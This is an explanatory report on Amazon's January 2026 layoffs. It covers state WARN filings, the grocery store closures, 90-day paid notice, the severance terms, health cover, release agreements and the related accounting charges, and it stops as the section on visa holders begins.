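Amazon's second headquarters, HQ2, is in Arlington, Virginia, and about 8,500 people worked there in January. Amazon could have laid off hundreds of them without having to tell the state.

Unlike Washington and California, Virginia has no lower threshold of its own, so only the federal rules apply. An employer that closes a site must give notice if 50 or more full-time employees there lose their jobs, and all five grocery stores were well above that number. If the site stays open, the threshold rises to 500 people or a third of the staff.

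A third of HQ2's staff would be more than 2,800 people, so the threshold that matters there is 500 layoffs. If HQ2 had lost about 4.6% of its staff, the same share as Amazon's corporate workforce worldwide, some 390 people would have lost their jobs. Amazon would not have had to file, because 500 is nearly 6% of HQ2's staff. It would, however, have to report closing a shop with 124 workers a few miles away.

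This is easy to miss because people often shorten the federal rule. Vanderbilt Law School's *Amazon Lays Off Thousands Amid Boosts in AI Investments* gives the threshold as 50 employees at a single site or at least 500 in total, leaving out the one-third test. Under that version, the lack of a notice would mean that fewer than 50 people at HQ2 had lost their jobs. Under the actual rule, it means only that fewer than 500 did within any 30 days, if HQ2 counts as a single site. If each building counted separately, the total could be higher.

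Local reports suggest that the real number was low. Matt de Ferranti, the chair of the Arlington County Board, expected no significant number of layoffs at HQ2, according to the version of the Reuters story that Virginia Business published. He based this on early conversations with Amazon, so it isn't independent evidence. Amazon declined to say how many of its 43,000 Virginia employees were affected, and it had not answered questions about HQ2 when ARLnow, a local news site, covered the announcement.

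Amazon had said more in October, when it told Egitto that the cuts would have no significant impact at HQ2 (*HQ2 left largely untouched as Amazon announces 14,000 corporate layoffs*). Neither Amazon nor de Ferranti defined "significant". A few dozen layoffs would easily fit both statements, and a couple of hundred might.

### New Jersey

The New Jersey notice covers 871 people, probably including some corporate staff. Magic 98.3's *Amazon Closes Fresh and Go Locations, Eliminates Over 1,800 Jobs* (2026) and Daily Voice's *Amazon, Blue Cross Among Biggest NJ Layoffs In Early 2026* (2026) give the same breakdown by county, drawn from state filings. Amazon was closing four Fresh stores in the state.

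| Area | People | Fresh stores closing |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen County | 417 | Lodi, Paramus |
| Passaic County | 240 | Woodland Park |
| Monmouth County | 141 | Eatontown |
| Hudson County | 44 | None |
| "Statewide" | 29 | None |
| **Total** | **871** | **4** |

The three counties with a Fresh store account for 798 people, or 92% of the total. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon to lay off nearly 1,000 Philly-area workers* (2026) also reported that the vast majority of those affected worked in counties with Fresh stores.

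The roles of the other 73 people are less clear. The 44 in Hudson County were probably corporate staff, since the county includes Jersey City, where Amazon cut 72 office jobs in the October round. The 29 listed as "Statewide" may have worked from home or supported several stores.

Some of the 798 could also be corporate staff. The 240 people in Passaic County would make the Woodland Park store bigger than any of the Virginia stores or the six in Pennsylvania, the largest of which had 205 workers. It may just have been a large store. The county figures don't include job titles, so we can't tell how many were store workers and how many were corporate, though 73 is a reasonable guess for the corporate part.

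Some websites give 240 as the total for the whole state. US WARN layoff notices lists 240 people for all four counties and "Statewide", but Daily Voice's breakdown shows that 240 is for Passaic County alone. That number comes first in the state's entry, and the software that copied the entry probably stopped there. Layoff Alert lists the same 240 three times, with two different dates. WARN Firehose's *WARN Act Layoffs in Passaic, New Jersey* adds 871 and 240 to get 1,111, which counts the Passaic workers twice and puts everyone else in the wrong county.

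*US WARN layoff notices* dates the New Jersey filing 1 January 2026, almost four weeks before Amazon announced the layoffs. The day is most likely a default, because the New Jersey Department of Labor's own list, *2026 WARN Notices*, gives only the month in which the state posted each notice.

News reports have also given the wrong reason for the New Jersey cuts. In a March column, New Jersey 101.5 (2026) gave Amazon's reasons as "reducing layers, removing bureaucracy", but those were Galetti's reasons for the corporate layoffs. Most of the 871 people were laid off because Amazon had decided to close the shop they worked in.

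### Store workers in other states

Amazon was closing 57 Fresh and 15 Go stores, most of them around 1 February, according to ROI-NJ's *Amazon is closing all Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go stores* (2026). Amazon said the stores had not given customers a distinctive enough experience or found an economic model that would work on a large scale. It planned to invest more in grocery delivery and to open more than 100 Whole Foods Market stores over the next few years, some in former Fresh stores.

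The store closures were a decision about a line of business and had little to do with layers of management. They are easy to confuse with the corporate layoffs because the two announcements came a day apart and Amazon offered 90 days' notice in both cases. Reuters treated them as one when it wrote that Amazon "began the corporate job cuts on Tuesday" by announcing the store closures.

The closures led to large filings in several other states. In Pennsylvania, Amazon gave notice for 983 people at six Fresh stores in and around Philadelphia, more than the number of corporate staff given notice in any state except Washington and California. Newsweek counted about 742 people at five stores in Maryland. In Washington, the notice for store workers, dated 28 January, covers 401 people at sites that WARN Firehose lists in Seattle, Bellevue, Mill Creek and Puyallup.

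California had the most store workers, but their number is uncertain. CaliforniaWarn, another website that copies state notices, lists 4,865 Amazon workers in 42 filings, all with a separation date of 28 April. Subtracting the 1,025 corporate employees leaves 3,840 store workers. But the corporate cuts took up 27 entries on the state's list, which would leave only 15 stores with an average of 256 workers each. The largest store closure on CaliforniaWarn, in Woodland Hills, affected 215. The website therefore probably omits some corporate entries, as US WARN layoff notices did, in which case there were more than 3,840 store workers. If it instead lists some stores twice, there were fewer.

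The figures for Long Island, New York, disagree by even more. Newsday, citing letters Amazon sent to local officials, reported that the closure of two Fresh stores there affected more than 300 jobs. Newsweek found only 115 in the state filings, 44 at one site and 71 at another. The filings may leave out part-time workers or people who had already moved to other Amazon jobs, but neither report explains the gap.

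Newsweek's article also includes 542 job losses at a site near Buffalo that was due to close on 30 May. That closure had a separate notice and a later date, and there is no sign that it was part of the January round.

### October layoffs that took effect in January

Many people in the October round left Amazon's payroll on 26 January. Their notices date from October 2025, but websites that sort by separation date list the notices under January 2026.

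In Washington, this applies to 2,303 people, whom WARN Firehose lists among the notices the state received in the fourth week of January. It counts 8,051 workers for that week across all employers, but that total wrongly includes the 2,303 and counts the 2,198 people in the January round twice. Correcting both errors reduces the total to 3,550.

WARNTracker's *Amazon Layoffs — Multiple Locations* (2026) contains a similar error. It lists 6,834 Amazon job losses on 26 January, including 4,606 in Washington, which is exactly twice 2,303. Its California entries, which total 1,496 people, look more reliable. They match the California EDD list for San Francisco, Santa Clara, Irvine and San Diego once the 50 people listed under "Newton Hamilton, CA" are counted in San Diego, where their office is.

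Mixing up Amazon's October and January notices for California would give the wrong picture of which offices were shrinking in January. Amazon cut 1,496 jobs in the state in October and 1,025 in January, even though the January round was larger worldwide. Job losses fell from 333 to 89 in Irvine, where Amazon had made cuts to its games business in October, but rose from 76 to 233 in Santa Clara.

New Jersey's October list has 72 people at Amazon in Jersey City and 67 at Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, in Newark, all with a separation date of 26 January. Audible's cuts were probably part of the October round too, although the list doesn't link them to Amazon. A search under Amazon's name would miss them, and could also miss January cuts at other subsidiaries.

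For New York, WARNTracker lists 660 people leaving on 26 January and another 287 on 28 January, while Layoff Alert lists 233 and six for the same dates. Amazon must have planned the 28 January cuts by the end of October, because that was the day the jobs were due to end and New York requires 90 days' notice. The date makes these cuts easy to confuse with the January round.

IBTimes UK's *Amazon's January Bloodbath Begins* describes filings from 2025, but it is easy to mistake for coverage of the January round, which it predates. It reported that separations would start on 26 January and continue through May in Washington, California, Virginia and New Jersey, four states that would soon have new notices. Amazon had said that the October round largely spared HQ2, so the mention of Virginia most likely refers to the closure in Sterling.

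In December 2025, Amazon told Washington state that it was cutting 84 corporate jobs in Seattle and Bellevue, with separations from 2 to 23 February 2026. Amazon said these cuts were not part of the October layoffs, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Discloses 84 Washington Job Cuts, Separate From October Layoffs*. They can't have been part of the January round either, because Amazon had started telling the people affected in early November.

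### How much of the January round do the filings account for?

New York is the only other state with a filing that clearly belongs to the January round. Fox Business' *Hundreds of NYC roles reportedly included in Amazon’s job reduction plan*, which relies on the New York Post, reports that Amazon laid off about 135 corporate employees at a Broadway office in Manhattan. The notice is dated 28 January and the separation date is 28 April. An unnamed source told the Post that Amazon had laid off more than 100 other people in New York and that further filings would follow.

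The table separates the groups. It leaves out the October cuts in New York, because their totals are too unreliable, and the later closure near Buffalo.

| State | Filing date | Separation date | Group | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 30 January 2026 | 28 April to late June | January round | 2,198 |
| California | 29 January 2026 | 28 April | January round | 1,025 |
| New York | 28 January 2026 | 28 April | January round | 135 |
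| New Jersey | January 2026 | 28 April | Probably January round | 73 |
| California | 28 January 2026 | 28 April | Store closures | About 3,840 |
| Pennsylvania | 29 January 2026 | Late April | Store closures | 983 |
| New Jersey | January 2026 | 28 April | Store closures, mostly | 798 |
| Maryland | – | 28 April | Store closures | 742 |
| Virginia | 28 January 2026 | From 27 April | Store closures | 691 |
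| Washington | 28 January 2026 | 28 April | Store closures | 401 |
| New York | – | 28 April | Store closures | 115, or over 300 |
| Washington | 28 October 2025 | 26 January | October round | 2,303 |
| California | 28 October 2025 | 26 January | October round | 1,496 |
| New Jersey | October 2025 | 26 January | October round | 72 |
| Virginia | 14 November 2025 | 30 January | Sterling closure | 247 |
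| Washington | December 2025 | 2 to 23 February | Other corporate cuts | 84 |

Washington, California and New York together reported 3,358 people in the January round, or 21.0% of the 16,000. New Jersey's 73 bring the total to 3,431, or 21.4%. Even if the Post's source was right about another 100 or so in New York, the share would be only about 22%.

The rows in the table add up to about 15,200 people, which is coincidentally close to the 16,000 in the January round (95%). More than three-quarters of those 15,200 were store workers, had lost their jobs in the October round or were part of some other cut, so the state filings account for far less of the January round than the total suggests.

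That leaves about 12,600 corporate jobs that these filings don't account for. Some were abroad, and others were presumably at American offices with cuts too small to report, as may have happened at HQ2. The filings don't show how many were in each group.

Washington and California, Amazon's two main West Coast states, accounted for a smaller share of the January cuts than of the October ones. They reported 3,799 people in the October round, or 27% of the 14,000 jobs Amazon announced, and 3,223 in January, or 20% of 16,000. The comparison is rough because the 14,000 may be net of hiring, which would make the 27% too high. If the 27% is accurate, a larger share of the January cuts fell in other states and countries, where Amazon disclosed the least.

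## How did the 90 paid days work?

Most of the Americans in the January round spent the 90 days on paid leave and then lost their jobs. Galetti's public message described the period as time to look for another role inside Amazon. Staff could do that, but nobody was guaranteed a role, and the email telling people they were losing their jobs didn't mention internal roles.

### What happened on the first day?

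Employees began receiving the email, signed by Galetti, on the morning of 28 January. Business Insider obtained a copy, according to Mediaweek, and Oneindia's *Amazon Sends Layoffs Email, 16,000 Jobs Cut Across US, UK And India* prints the text. Galetti wrote that Amazon was eliminating the recipients' roles after a "thorough review" of its organisation and priorities, and that their employment would end after a notification period. They would receive full pay and benefits "for the next 90 days" without having to work.

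Amazon told laid-off employees in writing and immediately restricted their building access. Galetti said security staff could help anyone already in an office to leave. Formal paperwork would arrive by the end of the day, and employees would soon be invited to book a conversation with a manager or someone from HR, where they could ask questions.

In the October round, Amazon had also sent two text messages shortly after the email. NDTV's *Unfortunately, Your Role Is Eliminated* reports that in one, Amazon told people to check their email before coming to work, and in the other, it gave them a help desk to call if they hadn't received an email about their role. Amazon sent the texts to keep people from finding out about their layoff at the office door, when their badges didn't work.

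Galetti wrote that staff could still use their personal devices to access their Amazon email, Chime (Amazon's app for calls and messages) and A to Z (an app for HR matters such as pay and benefits). She asked them to keep their YubiKey, a small physical key used for logging in, because Amazon would contact them mainly by email.

She did not list work computers or Slack. In *Amazon laid-off workers face stagnant job market in Seattle*, a software engineer with more than ten years at Amazon told Fu that he was locked out of his work computer immediately after losing his job. Days earlier, he and his colleagues had shared their worries about layoffs on Slack. Now, he said, "there's no one you can talk to". He planned to apply to other Amazon teams, and losing touch with colleagues probably made it harder to learn which ones were hiring.

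Some people may have had less access than the email promised. Storyboard18 (2026) quotes Amanda Goodall, a workforce strategist, who wrote on X that people could see their inboxes but not open them, and that work alerts kept arriving after their roles had ended. Being unable to open email would have been a serious problem for anyone waiting for layoff paperwork. But Goodall was commenting from outside Amazon, and none of the employees Storyboard18 names describes this.

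### How long did the pay last?

For example, for a software engineer in Seattle notified on 28 January, the 60 days' notice that federal and Washington law require would have ended on 29 March. Amazon's 90 days ended on 28 April, the earliest separation date in its Washington notice.

If the engineer earned $150,000 a year (a made-up figure), the 90 days were worth about $37,000 before tax. That includes about $12,300 for the last 30 days, which the law did not require. Severance would be in addition to the $37,000.

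Some people in Washington had separation dates as late as the end of June. Any of them who received notice on 28 January would have stayed on the payroll for about five more months. Amazon may have notified some of them later, or kept them working to hand over projects.

An employee who resigned early would probably have lost the rest of the pay. In its notice to Virginia about the grocery store closures, Amazon (2026) wrote that employees would receive wages and benefits through their separation date "provided they do not resign" before then. That letter covers store workers, but its sentence about internal transfers is the same as the one in the Washington corporate notice, so the rule on resigning was probably the same for corporate employees. If the Seattle engineer had resigned on 29 March to start a job elsewhere, they would have given up the last 30 days of pay.

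It is unclear whether American staff could start a new job elsewhere without resigning from Amazon. Staff in Ireland could not, according to Cup of Code's *Layoffs 2026*, a blog post by an engineer who lost her job there in the October round.

#### What happened to shares?

Amazon pays many corporate employees partly in restricted stock units (RSUs), which vest, or turn into shares, on set dates if the employee still works there. RSUs kept vesting during paid notice in Ireland, according to Cup of Code. They probably did in the United States too, because staff there also remained employed until their separation date. However, Galetti promised "full pay and benefits" in her email without mentioning shares.

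If vesting did continue, an employee with a separation date of 28 April would have received shares due on 15 April and normally lost those due on 15 May. Goodall also claimed that some layoffs came just before people's shares were due to vest. Someone who learned of the layoff on 28 January and had shares due a week later would still have received them. Employees whose shares were due soon after the separation date had the most to lose. Storyboard18 gives no example that would show whether Goodall meant the notice date or the separation date.

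### How much of the 90 days did the law require?

How the 90 days worked depends on the state and the size of the layoff. New York, New Jersey and Maine require 90 days' notice of a mass layoff, according to Vanderbilt Law School, compared with 60 in Washington and California. The table applies these rules to the January layoffs Amazon reported to each state.

| Place | Notice required | Extra days Amazon gave | People reported |
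|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 60 days | 30 or more | 2,198 |
| California | 60 days | 30 | 1,025 |
| New York | 90 days | None | 135 |
| New Jersey | 90 days | None | Probably 73 |
| Sites with layoffs too small for any of these laws | None | 90 | Unknown |

About 94% of the people in these filings were in states where Amazon gave at least 30 days more than the law required. For some, such as those laid off at HQ2 or at one of the smaller California offices, the law may not have required any of the 90 days.

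The dates on the notices fit these rules. Amazon's New York notice came exactly 90 days before the separation date. The California and Washington notices came a day or two later, which would have been too late for a 28 April separation in a state that requires 90 days' notice.

These laws require 60 or 90 days' notice, but employers can expect people to work until the end of it. Amazon chose to release the affected staff from work, even in New York and New Jersey, which gave them about three months to look for a job full-time while being paid.

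A Vanderbilt Law School article about the October round, written by a law student, suggests that Amazon may have offered 90 days to comply with the stricter state laws. That could explain why the period was 90 days rather than, say, 75, but not why Amazon offered the same period in Washington and California, where most of the reported cuts were. A single timetable is simpler to run, and it lowers the risk of a lawsuit if Amazon has misjudged which law applies to someone. Workers can sue over missing notice in federal court, as former employees of Tesla and Twitter have done.

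The extra time was also cheap for Amazon. If all 3,223 people in the Washington and California filings earned the hypothetical $150,000 a year, another 30 days of pay would cost about $40 million, roughly 0.2% of Amazon's most recent quarterly profit.

### Who was left out of "most US-based employees"?

Galetti did not say which American employees would not get the 90 days. In October she had written "most employees" and explained that the timing would vary with local laws. In January she dealt with other countries separately, so foreign law can't be why she again wrote "most".

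Amazon doesn't seem to have excluded anyone in Washington from the 90 days, since its notice there, quoted by Dailyfly, covered "all affected employees". It may have said "most" to allow for people who would get longer than 90 days, such as those leaving in June, or it may have given a shorter period to some people in states where it filed no notice. The laid-off workers who spoke to Fu reported about three months of paid leave, but they were talking to a Seattle newspaper and probably lived in Washington.

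### Could people move to another job at Amazon?

In her public message, Galetti put the internal job search first, followed by severance and other help for people who didn't find a role or chose not to look. Her email to the people losing their jobs instead lists the paid non-working period, a severance offer with other benefits, help finding work outside Amazon, and online training. She also included answers to common questions about pay, benefits and next steps. Oneindia does not print those answers, which may have covered internal applications.

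Both messages describe the same 90 days, but someone who read only the public message might think Amazon was trying to place people in new teams, while an employee who read only the email would reasonably conclude that they were leaving. The email was closer to what employees could count on, because they were certain to be paid but might not get a new role.

The Washington notice exempted only employees who "accept internal transfer opportunities" before their separation date, so applying or interviewing was not enough. The Seattle engineer had to accept an offer before 28 April, and there is no public indication of whether Amazon would extend the date for someone still in the hiring process.

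Amazon did not promise an interview, or a job at the same grade or salary. In October 2025, it had told staff that its recruiters would "prioritize internal candidates" to help as many people as possible find new roles. The January message did not include this, so people in that round had no public commitment to priority, though recruiters may still have given it.

Employees who were losing their jobs couldn't use their seniority to take a less senior colleague's place either. Amazon wrote in the Virginia letter that it and its affiliates do not allow this practice, known as "bumping". The wording covers the whole company, so even long-serving employees would have had to find a vacancy to stay.

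An employee in Ireland who moved to another team usually gave up severance, according to Cup of Code, and Galetti's message implies the same for the United States. The blog's author decided not to look for an internal role because her team and project were gone, and she did not want to give up "down-payment-sized" money to avoid an uncertain job search. A low number of transfers would therefore not necessarily mean that Amazon had turned people away. Some employees would have preferred the severance, and under Galetti's wording they could take it without applying for an internal role.

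### How many people found another role?

Amazon has not published how many people in either round moved to other jobs at the company. Gallego (2025), a US senator from Arizona, asked Jassy in a letter on 1 December how many laid-off employees had moved into comparable positions or begun retraining for them, and whether they got preference when they applied. People in the October round were then about a third of the way through their 90 days. Gallego wanted written answers by 15 December, but no reply from Amazon appears to be public.

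The number of openings is also unknown, because Galetti did not say which "strategic areas" would keep hiring or how many people they needed. Competition for some of the jobs must have been strong, because the hundreds of software engineers who lost their jobs in Washington began looking at the same time. The October group had only just finished its own 90 days, so some of the most suitable vacancies may already have been filled.

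Some people also lost the colleagues who might have recommended them. Storyboard18 reports that Yi Shen, a senior engineer with almost eight years at Amazon, wrote on LinkedIn that the layoffs had hit his entire team. In Ireland, the October cuts eliminated a team of about 30. Cup of Code describes the team's members competing for the same jobs outside Amazon while helping each other practise for interviews.

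Three months was also short for a search outside Amazon. Laura Close, who runs a career coaching business for technology workers in Seattle, told Fu that her clients' searches now usually took 12 to 18 months, up from four to nine. If that was typical, the 90 days covered at most a quarter of a search. But people who hire a coach may have more trouble than most, and Close has a business interest in the subject. Anneliese Vance-Sherman, the chief labour economist at Washington's Employment Security Department, was somewhat less pessimistic, saying technology workers were still likely to find jobs but were having a harder search than ever before. Unemployment in Seattle had risen from 4.3% in August to 4.8% in December, slightly above the national rate of 4.4%.

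An internal move could be quicker, since the applicant already knows the company. But the engineer who told Fu he planned to apply to other teams was dreading the process, and her article came out the week of the announcement, too early to report whether he found a place. There seems to be no published account of how an attempt to transfer turned out for anyone in the January round.

The closest thing to later evidence is from September 2026, when Amazon was contacting former employees about jobs in AI, machine learning and cloud computing. Kumar's *Amazon Reaches Out To Former Employees* reports that they included some people Amazon had laid off in recent cuts. Business Standard's *Amazon reaches out to former workers for AI, cloud jobs* (2026) describes a recruiter-led effort aimed at former AI and machine learning staff, and says Amazon would also consider former employees for other openings.

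Amazon said that rehiring former staff was a normal practice. Even so, the outreach suggests that some people whose skills Amazon would soon want did not move to new roles there during the 90 days. The vacancies might not have existed in the spring, and some of these people might have chosen severance over a new role, so the internal search may not have failed. The two articles don't make clear how many of the people Amazon contacted had lost their jobs in January.

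## What severance and other support did Amazon offer?

Amazon offered severance to employees who left at the end of the paid notice period, along with health insurance benefits, job-search help and online training. It published no formula for the severance. The best available evidence suggests a week's base pay for each six months of service, up to 20 weeks, but it comes from people laid off in 2022 and May 2026. Nobody laid off in the January round seems to have published their terms.

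### What did Amazon promise?

In her January message, published by Amazon, Galetti listed "severance pay, outplacement services, health insurance benefits (as applicable), and more". Outplacement is help finding a job elsewhere, paid for by the former employer. According to Mediaweek, the email to people losing their jobs also offered 12 months of free access to AWS Skill Builder, Amazon's online training service for cloud computing.

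Neither message gave an amount. The formal paperwork presumably included each employee's figures, but no copy from the January round appears to be public.

Galetti had promised nearly the same things in October, except that she wrote "health insurance benefits" without "as applicable". Business Insider's *Read the email Amazon is sending to laid-off employees* prints the October email to affected staff in full. The email offered "transitional benefits as applicable by country", which suggests that "as applicable" in January also referred to differences between countries. Continued health insurance matters most in the United States, where many people get their cover through an employer. The email also offered staff free, confidential support at any hour through Amazon's employee assistance service.

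### How much was the severance?

The only 2026 account of the severance formula comes from an anonymous Reddit user cited in The American Bazaar's *Got laid off today* (2026), who said they lost their job at Amazon in May after more than nine years. The user reported one week of pay for every six months of service, up to 20 weeks, plus six months of insurance premiums.

There are good reasons to believe this comment, although anonymous comments are normally weak evidence. The user said they were close to the maximum, which is consistent with the 18 weeks that nine years would earn. Fortune (2022) also reported the same formula for Amazon's layoffs that began in November 2022.

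Amazon therefore seems to have used the same formula before and after the January round, so it probably used it in January too. The package Amazon described in May 2026 also had the same main parts as January's: a separation payment, health cover and job placement services. But Amazon could have changed the terms for a round as large as January's.

The American Bazaar also quotes a Reddit user who lost their job in the January round. They quickly found a fully remote job and wrote that "essentially my entire severance is going straight into the bank". This suggests that they kept their severance after finding work elsewhere, but they didn't say how much it was.

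Some websites give other figures without saying where they got them:

- *Amazon's 2025 Layoffs* puts severance for corporate staff at one to two weeks' pay per year of service. The upper figure matches the Reddit user's formula, but the lower one is half as generous. The page also describes a 60-day notice period outside New York, so it may be based on older layoffs.
- Laid Off Launch, a website for job seekers, gives typical severance as two to four months in one place and two to six months in another. Six months is about 26 weeks, more than the reported maximum, so the site may be adding notice pay to severance.

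Neither is a good guide to what someone in the January round received.

#### What would the formula give?

The hypothetical Seattle engineer on $150,000 would receive about $37,000 in pay for the 90-day notice period. Severance would depend on length of service. The table shows pre-tax amounts, assuming the reported formula applied.

| Years at Amazon | Weeks of severance | Severance | Notice pay | Total |
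|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $5,800 | $37,000 | $42,800 |
| 5 | 10 | $28,800 | $37,000 | $65,800 |
| 10 | 20 | $57,700 | $37,000 | $94,700 |
| 15 | 20 | $57,700 | $37,000 | $94,700 |

Ninety days is almost 13 weeks, so at any salary, notice pay was worth more than severance for anyone with less than about six and a half years at Amazon. For someone hired in 2024 or 2025, severance would have added only a few weeks' pay to the three months' pay they had already received.

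Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered much more severance than Amazon in the layoffs it announced in November 2022. According to Fortune, it gave 16 weeks of pay plus two weeks for each year of service, with no maximum. Amazon's formula also works out at two weeks a year, but it has a maximum and doesn't include the extra 16 weeks. An employee with five years' service would have received 26 weeks of severance at Meta and 10 at Amazon, and one with 20 years' service would have received 56 weeks at Meta and 20 at Amazon. Amazon's notice period narrows these gaps if Meta's staff had a shorter one.

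### What happened to health insurance?

Amazon kept employees on its health insurance during the notice period. After that, COBRA, a US federal law, generally lets people stay on a former employer's plan for up to 18 months. They usually have to pay the whole premium, including the part the employer used to pay, plus a small fee. Help with premiums can therefore be worth thousands of dollars, especially to someone with a family.

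If the terms from May 2026 also applied in January, Amazon covered six months of premiums, and the Seattle engineer would have had that help until late October, nine months after the layoff announcement. It is unclear whether Amazon would have paid the full premium or only the share it paid for current staff.

In 2022, Amazon's help with health insurance depended on length of service. Fortune reported that the company gave people $297 towards COBRA for each week of severance, so someone with a year at Amazon would have received $594 and someone with ten years or more $5,940. Six months of help for everyone would be a clear improvement for newer staff, who get little severance.

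### What did employees have to agree to?

No federal law requires private employers to pay severance. American companies usually offer it only to employees who sign a release giving up the right to sue over matters such as discrimination or unfair dismissal.

Amazon probably asked employees laid off in January to release legal claims in exchange for severance. Its email described the severance as an offer, which implies that employees had to accept something. But none of the published messages mentions a release, and without the paperwork we can't tell which claims it would have covered.

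Galetti told staff they would receive the separate notice pay and did not ask them to sign anything for it. For a release of legal claims to be valid, an employer generally has to give employees something they aren't already owed, so Amazon could not have relied on pay that the notice laws required.

#### Did older workers get more time?

If Amazon asked for a release covering age discrimination claims, it had to give workers aged 40 or over at least 45 days to consider the offer. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, a 1990 federal law, sets this minimum for group layoffs. It also gives workers seven days after signing to change their minds. An employee who received an agreement on 28 January would have had until at least 14 March to decide.

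The same law requires employers to give these workers a list of the job titles and ages of the people selected for the layoff, and of those in the same part of the company who were not. Such lists could show things that the state filings do not, such as whether managers in a particular department were more likely to lose their jobs than the engineers who worked for them. No list from the January round seems to be public.

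#### What happened to unvested shares?

Some people could have lost more in shares that had not vested by the separation date than they received in severance. If the Seattle engineer had five years' service and $40,000 of shares due to vest on 15 May, the lost shares would have been worth more than the $28,800 in severance.

The terms may have been more generous in 2022. Fortune reported that shares would continue to vest "during that time period", right after describing the weeks of severance. Read literally, this means vesting continued for up to 20 weeks after people left. Under that rule, the engineer's ten weeks would have run from 28 April to 7 July, and the May shares would have vested. But Fortune may have meant the notice period, when staff were still employed and vesting would be expected anyway. There is no account of either arrangement for people leaving in the January round.

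A former employee also told Fortune that laid-off staff didn't have to repay signing and relocation bonuses. Companies often reclaim these bonuses when someone leaves within a year or two, so the waiver could matter a lot to recent hires. It is unclear whether Amazon did the same in January.

### What did the grocery store workers get?

Workers at the closing Amazon Fresh stores also got 90 days of pay and benefits and an offer of severance. Briefly's *Amazon is laying off thousands of workers as it closes Fresh stores*, which summarises messages to staff that Business Insider saw, reports a severance package but gives no amount, so it is unclear whether store workers had the same formula as corporate staff.

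Chain Drug Review's *Amazon to shutter all Go and Fresh stores* instead says that employees who didn't move to another job would receive 90 days of pay and benefits "as part of a severance package", which could suggest that the 90 days were most or all of the severance. Business Insider's account, which treats pay until 28 April and severance as separate, is more reliable because it comes from the messages themselves.

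Because store workers' hours can vary from week to week, Amazon based their notice pay on either the minimum hours for their class of employee or their average hours over the previous 60 days, whichever was higher. If Amazon counted back from the closure announcement on 27 January, the 60 days began in late November and included the busy weeks before Christmas, which probably raised the average for many workers.

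Fresh stores in California, unlike most others, were due to stay open until mid-March because of a state law. They employed about 3,900 people, according to Briefly. Some of those workers presumably spent about half of their 90 days serving customers, while corporate staff could spend all 90 looking for a job.

Amazon also offered store workers career advice and the chance to apply for other roles at the company. *Briefly* mentions transfers within the grocery business, while *Chain Drug Review* lists jobs in warehouses, logistics and operations. Those jobs may have been easier to get than corporate roles because Amazon has far more of them.

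### What does New Jersey law require?

New Jersey is unusual in requiring severance for large layoffs. Since April 2023, its version of the WARN Act has entitled workers to one week's pay for each full year of service. The law applies to employers with at least 100 employees when 50 or more people lose their jobs within 30 days. Employers that give less than 90 days' notice owe another four weeks' pay, but Amazon seems to have given enough notice.

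Amazon's New Jersey filing lists 44 probable corporate staff in Hudson County. They would be too few for the law to cover on their own, but it can count several workplaces in the state together. On that reading, the law would cover the filing's corporate staff even though most of the people listed worked in shops.

For most corporate employees, the law would not have increased the amount of severance. Employers have to pay the legal minimum or their own severance, whichever is greater, but not both. Amazon's reported formula gives two weeks per year of service, twice the legal minimum, up to a maximum of 20 weeks after ten years. The legal minimum has no cap, but it exceeds Amazon's formula only after more than 20 years of service.

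The law could still help corporate staff who didn't want to sign a release. In New Jersey, an employee can't give up the required severance unless the state's labour commissioner or a court approves. If the $150,000 engineer had worked in Jersey City for five years, Amazon would have owed them five weeks' pay, or about $14,400, even if they signed nothing. It could have made only the other five weeks conditional on a release.

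Store workers may have had more to gain from the law, since it sets a minimum and their severance terms are unknown. Part-time workers count too. But the amounts would be small. Someone who earned $600 a week and had worked in a store for three full years would be owed $1,800, and someone who had been there for 11 months would be owed nothing. The law covers only workplaces that the employer has operated for more than three years, so coverage at a newer store might depend on whether it counted together with Amazon's older sites.

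### How much did severance cost Amazon?

Amazon's financial results include two large severance charges, both for quarters that ended before the January round. For the third quarter of 2025, Amazon (2025) reported $1.8 billion in estimated costs, "primarily related to planned role eliminations". For the fourth quarter, Amazon (2026) reported another $730 million without specifying which layoffs it covered. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* gives a total of about $2.7 billion for the year, so most of the remaining $170 million or so must date from the first half of 2025. The total equaled 3.4% of Amazon's 2025 operating profit.

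Amazon announced the January layoffs in the first quarter of 2026, but it listed no severance charge when it reported its operating profit for that quarter (Amazon, 2026). Its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), doesn't attribute any change in operating expenses to severance either. Amazon had probably recorded most of the cost of the layoffs in 2025.

American accounting rules allow that. A company with a standing severance plan records the cost once layoffs are probable and it can estimate the amount, even if staff don't know yet, whereas a company making a one-off offer has to tell them first. Amazon charged $1.8 billion to a quarter that ended on 30 September, four weeks before it announced the October round. This suggests that it had a standing plan, which is another reason to think the formula was the same in 2022, January 2026 and May 2026.

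#### Can the charges show what people received?

It is tempting to divide each charge by the number of jobs cut, but the result depends on which layoffs each charge covered.

| Assumption | Charge | Jobs | Average per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter charge covers only the October round | $1.8 billion | 14,000 | $129,000 |
| Fourth-quarter charge covers only the January round | $730 million | 16,000 | $46,000 |
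| The two charges together cover both rounds | $2.53 billion | 30,000 | $84,000 |

If each charge covered one round, the average cost per job would be almost three times as high in October as in January. That difference is hard to explain if the formula was the same, so the third-quarter charge more likely included some of the January cuts. This would fit Reuters' October report that Amazon was aiming for about 30,000 cuts in all.

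Even the combined average of $84,000 looks too high to be severance alone. If everyone had worked at Amazon for at least ten years and received the full 20 weeks, the average salary would have to be about $219,000. Many people had been there for less time, so the charges probably include other costs. The most obvious one is pay for the notice period, because those employees were no longer working. The charges may also include health insurance and payments required by law in other countries.

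Some of the money was probably for people outside the two corporate rounds. Amazon recorded part of the 2025 charges under "Fulfillment", a category that includes the costs of running warehouses, customer service centres and physical shops. The fourth-quarter charge might therefore include severance for grocery store workers. Amazon also wrote down assets by $610 million that quarter, mainly in connection with its physical stores.

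The charges are estimates too, because Amazon would have had to predict how many people would find another role at the company and give up their severance. The charges also do not show what employees lost in unvested shares. The $84,000 figure is therefore a rough guide to Amazon's cost per job cut, and most people in the January round probably received much less than that in severance.

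## What did the terms mean for visa holders and for staff outside the United States?

Amazon employees in the United States on work visas risked losing their right to stay as well as their jobs. Someone whom Amazon notified on 28 January and paid until 28 April probably had until 27 June to find a new employer, change to another visa status or leave the country. Galetti's public promise of 90 days covered only staff based in the United States. Amazon has not published how many people in the January round were on US work visas or based abroad.

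### How long can someone stay after losing a job?

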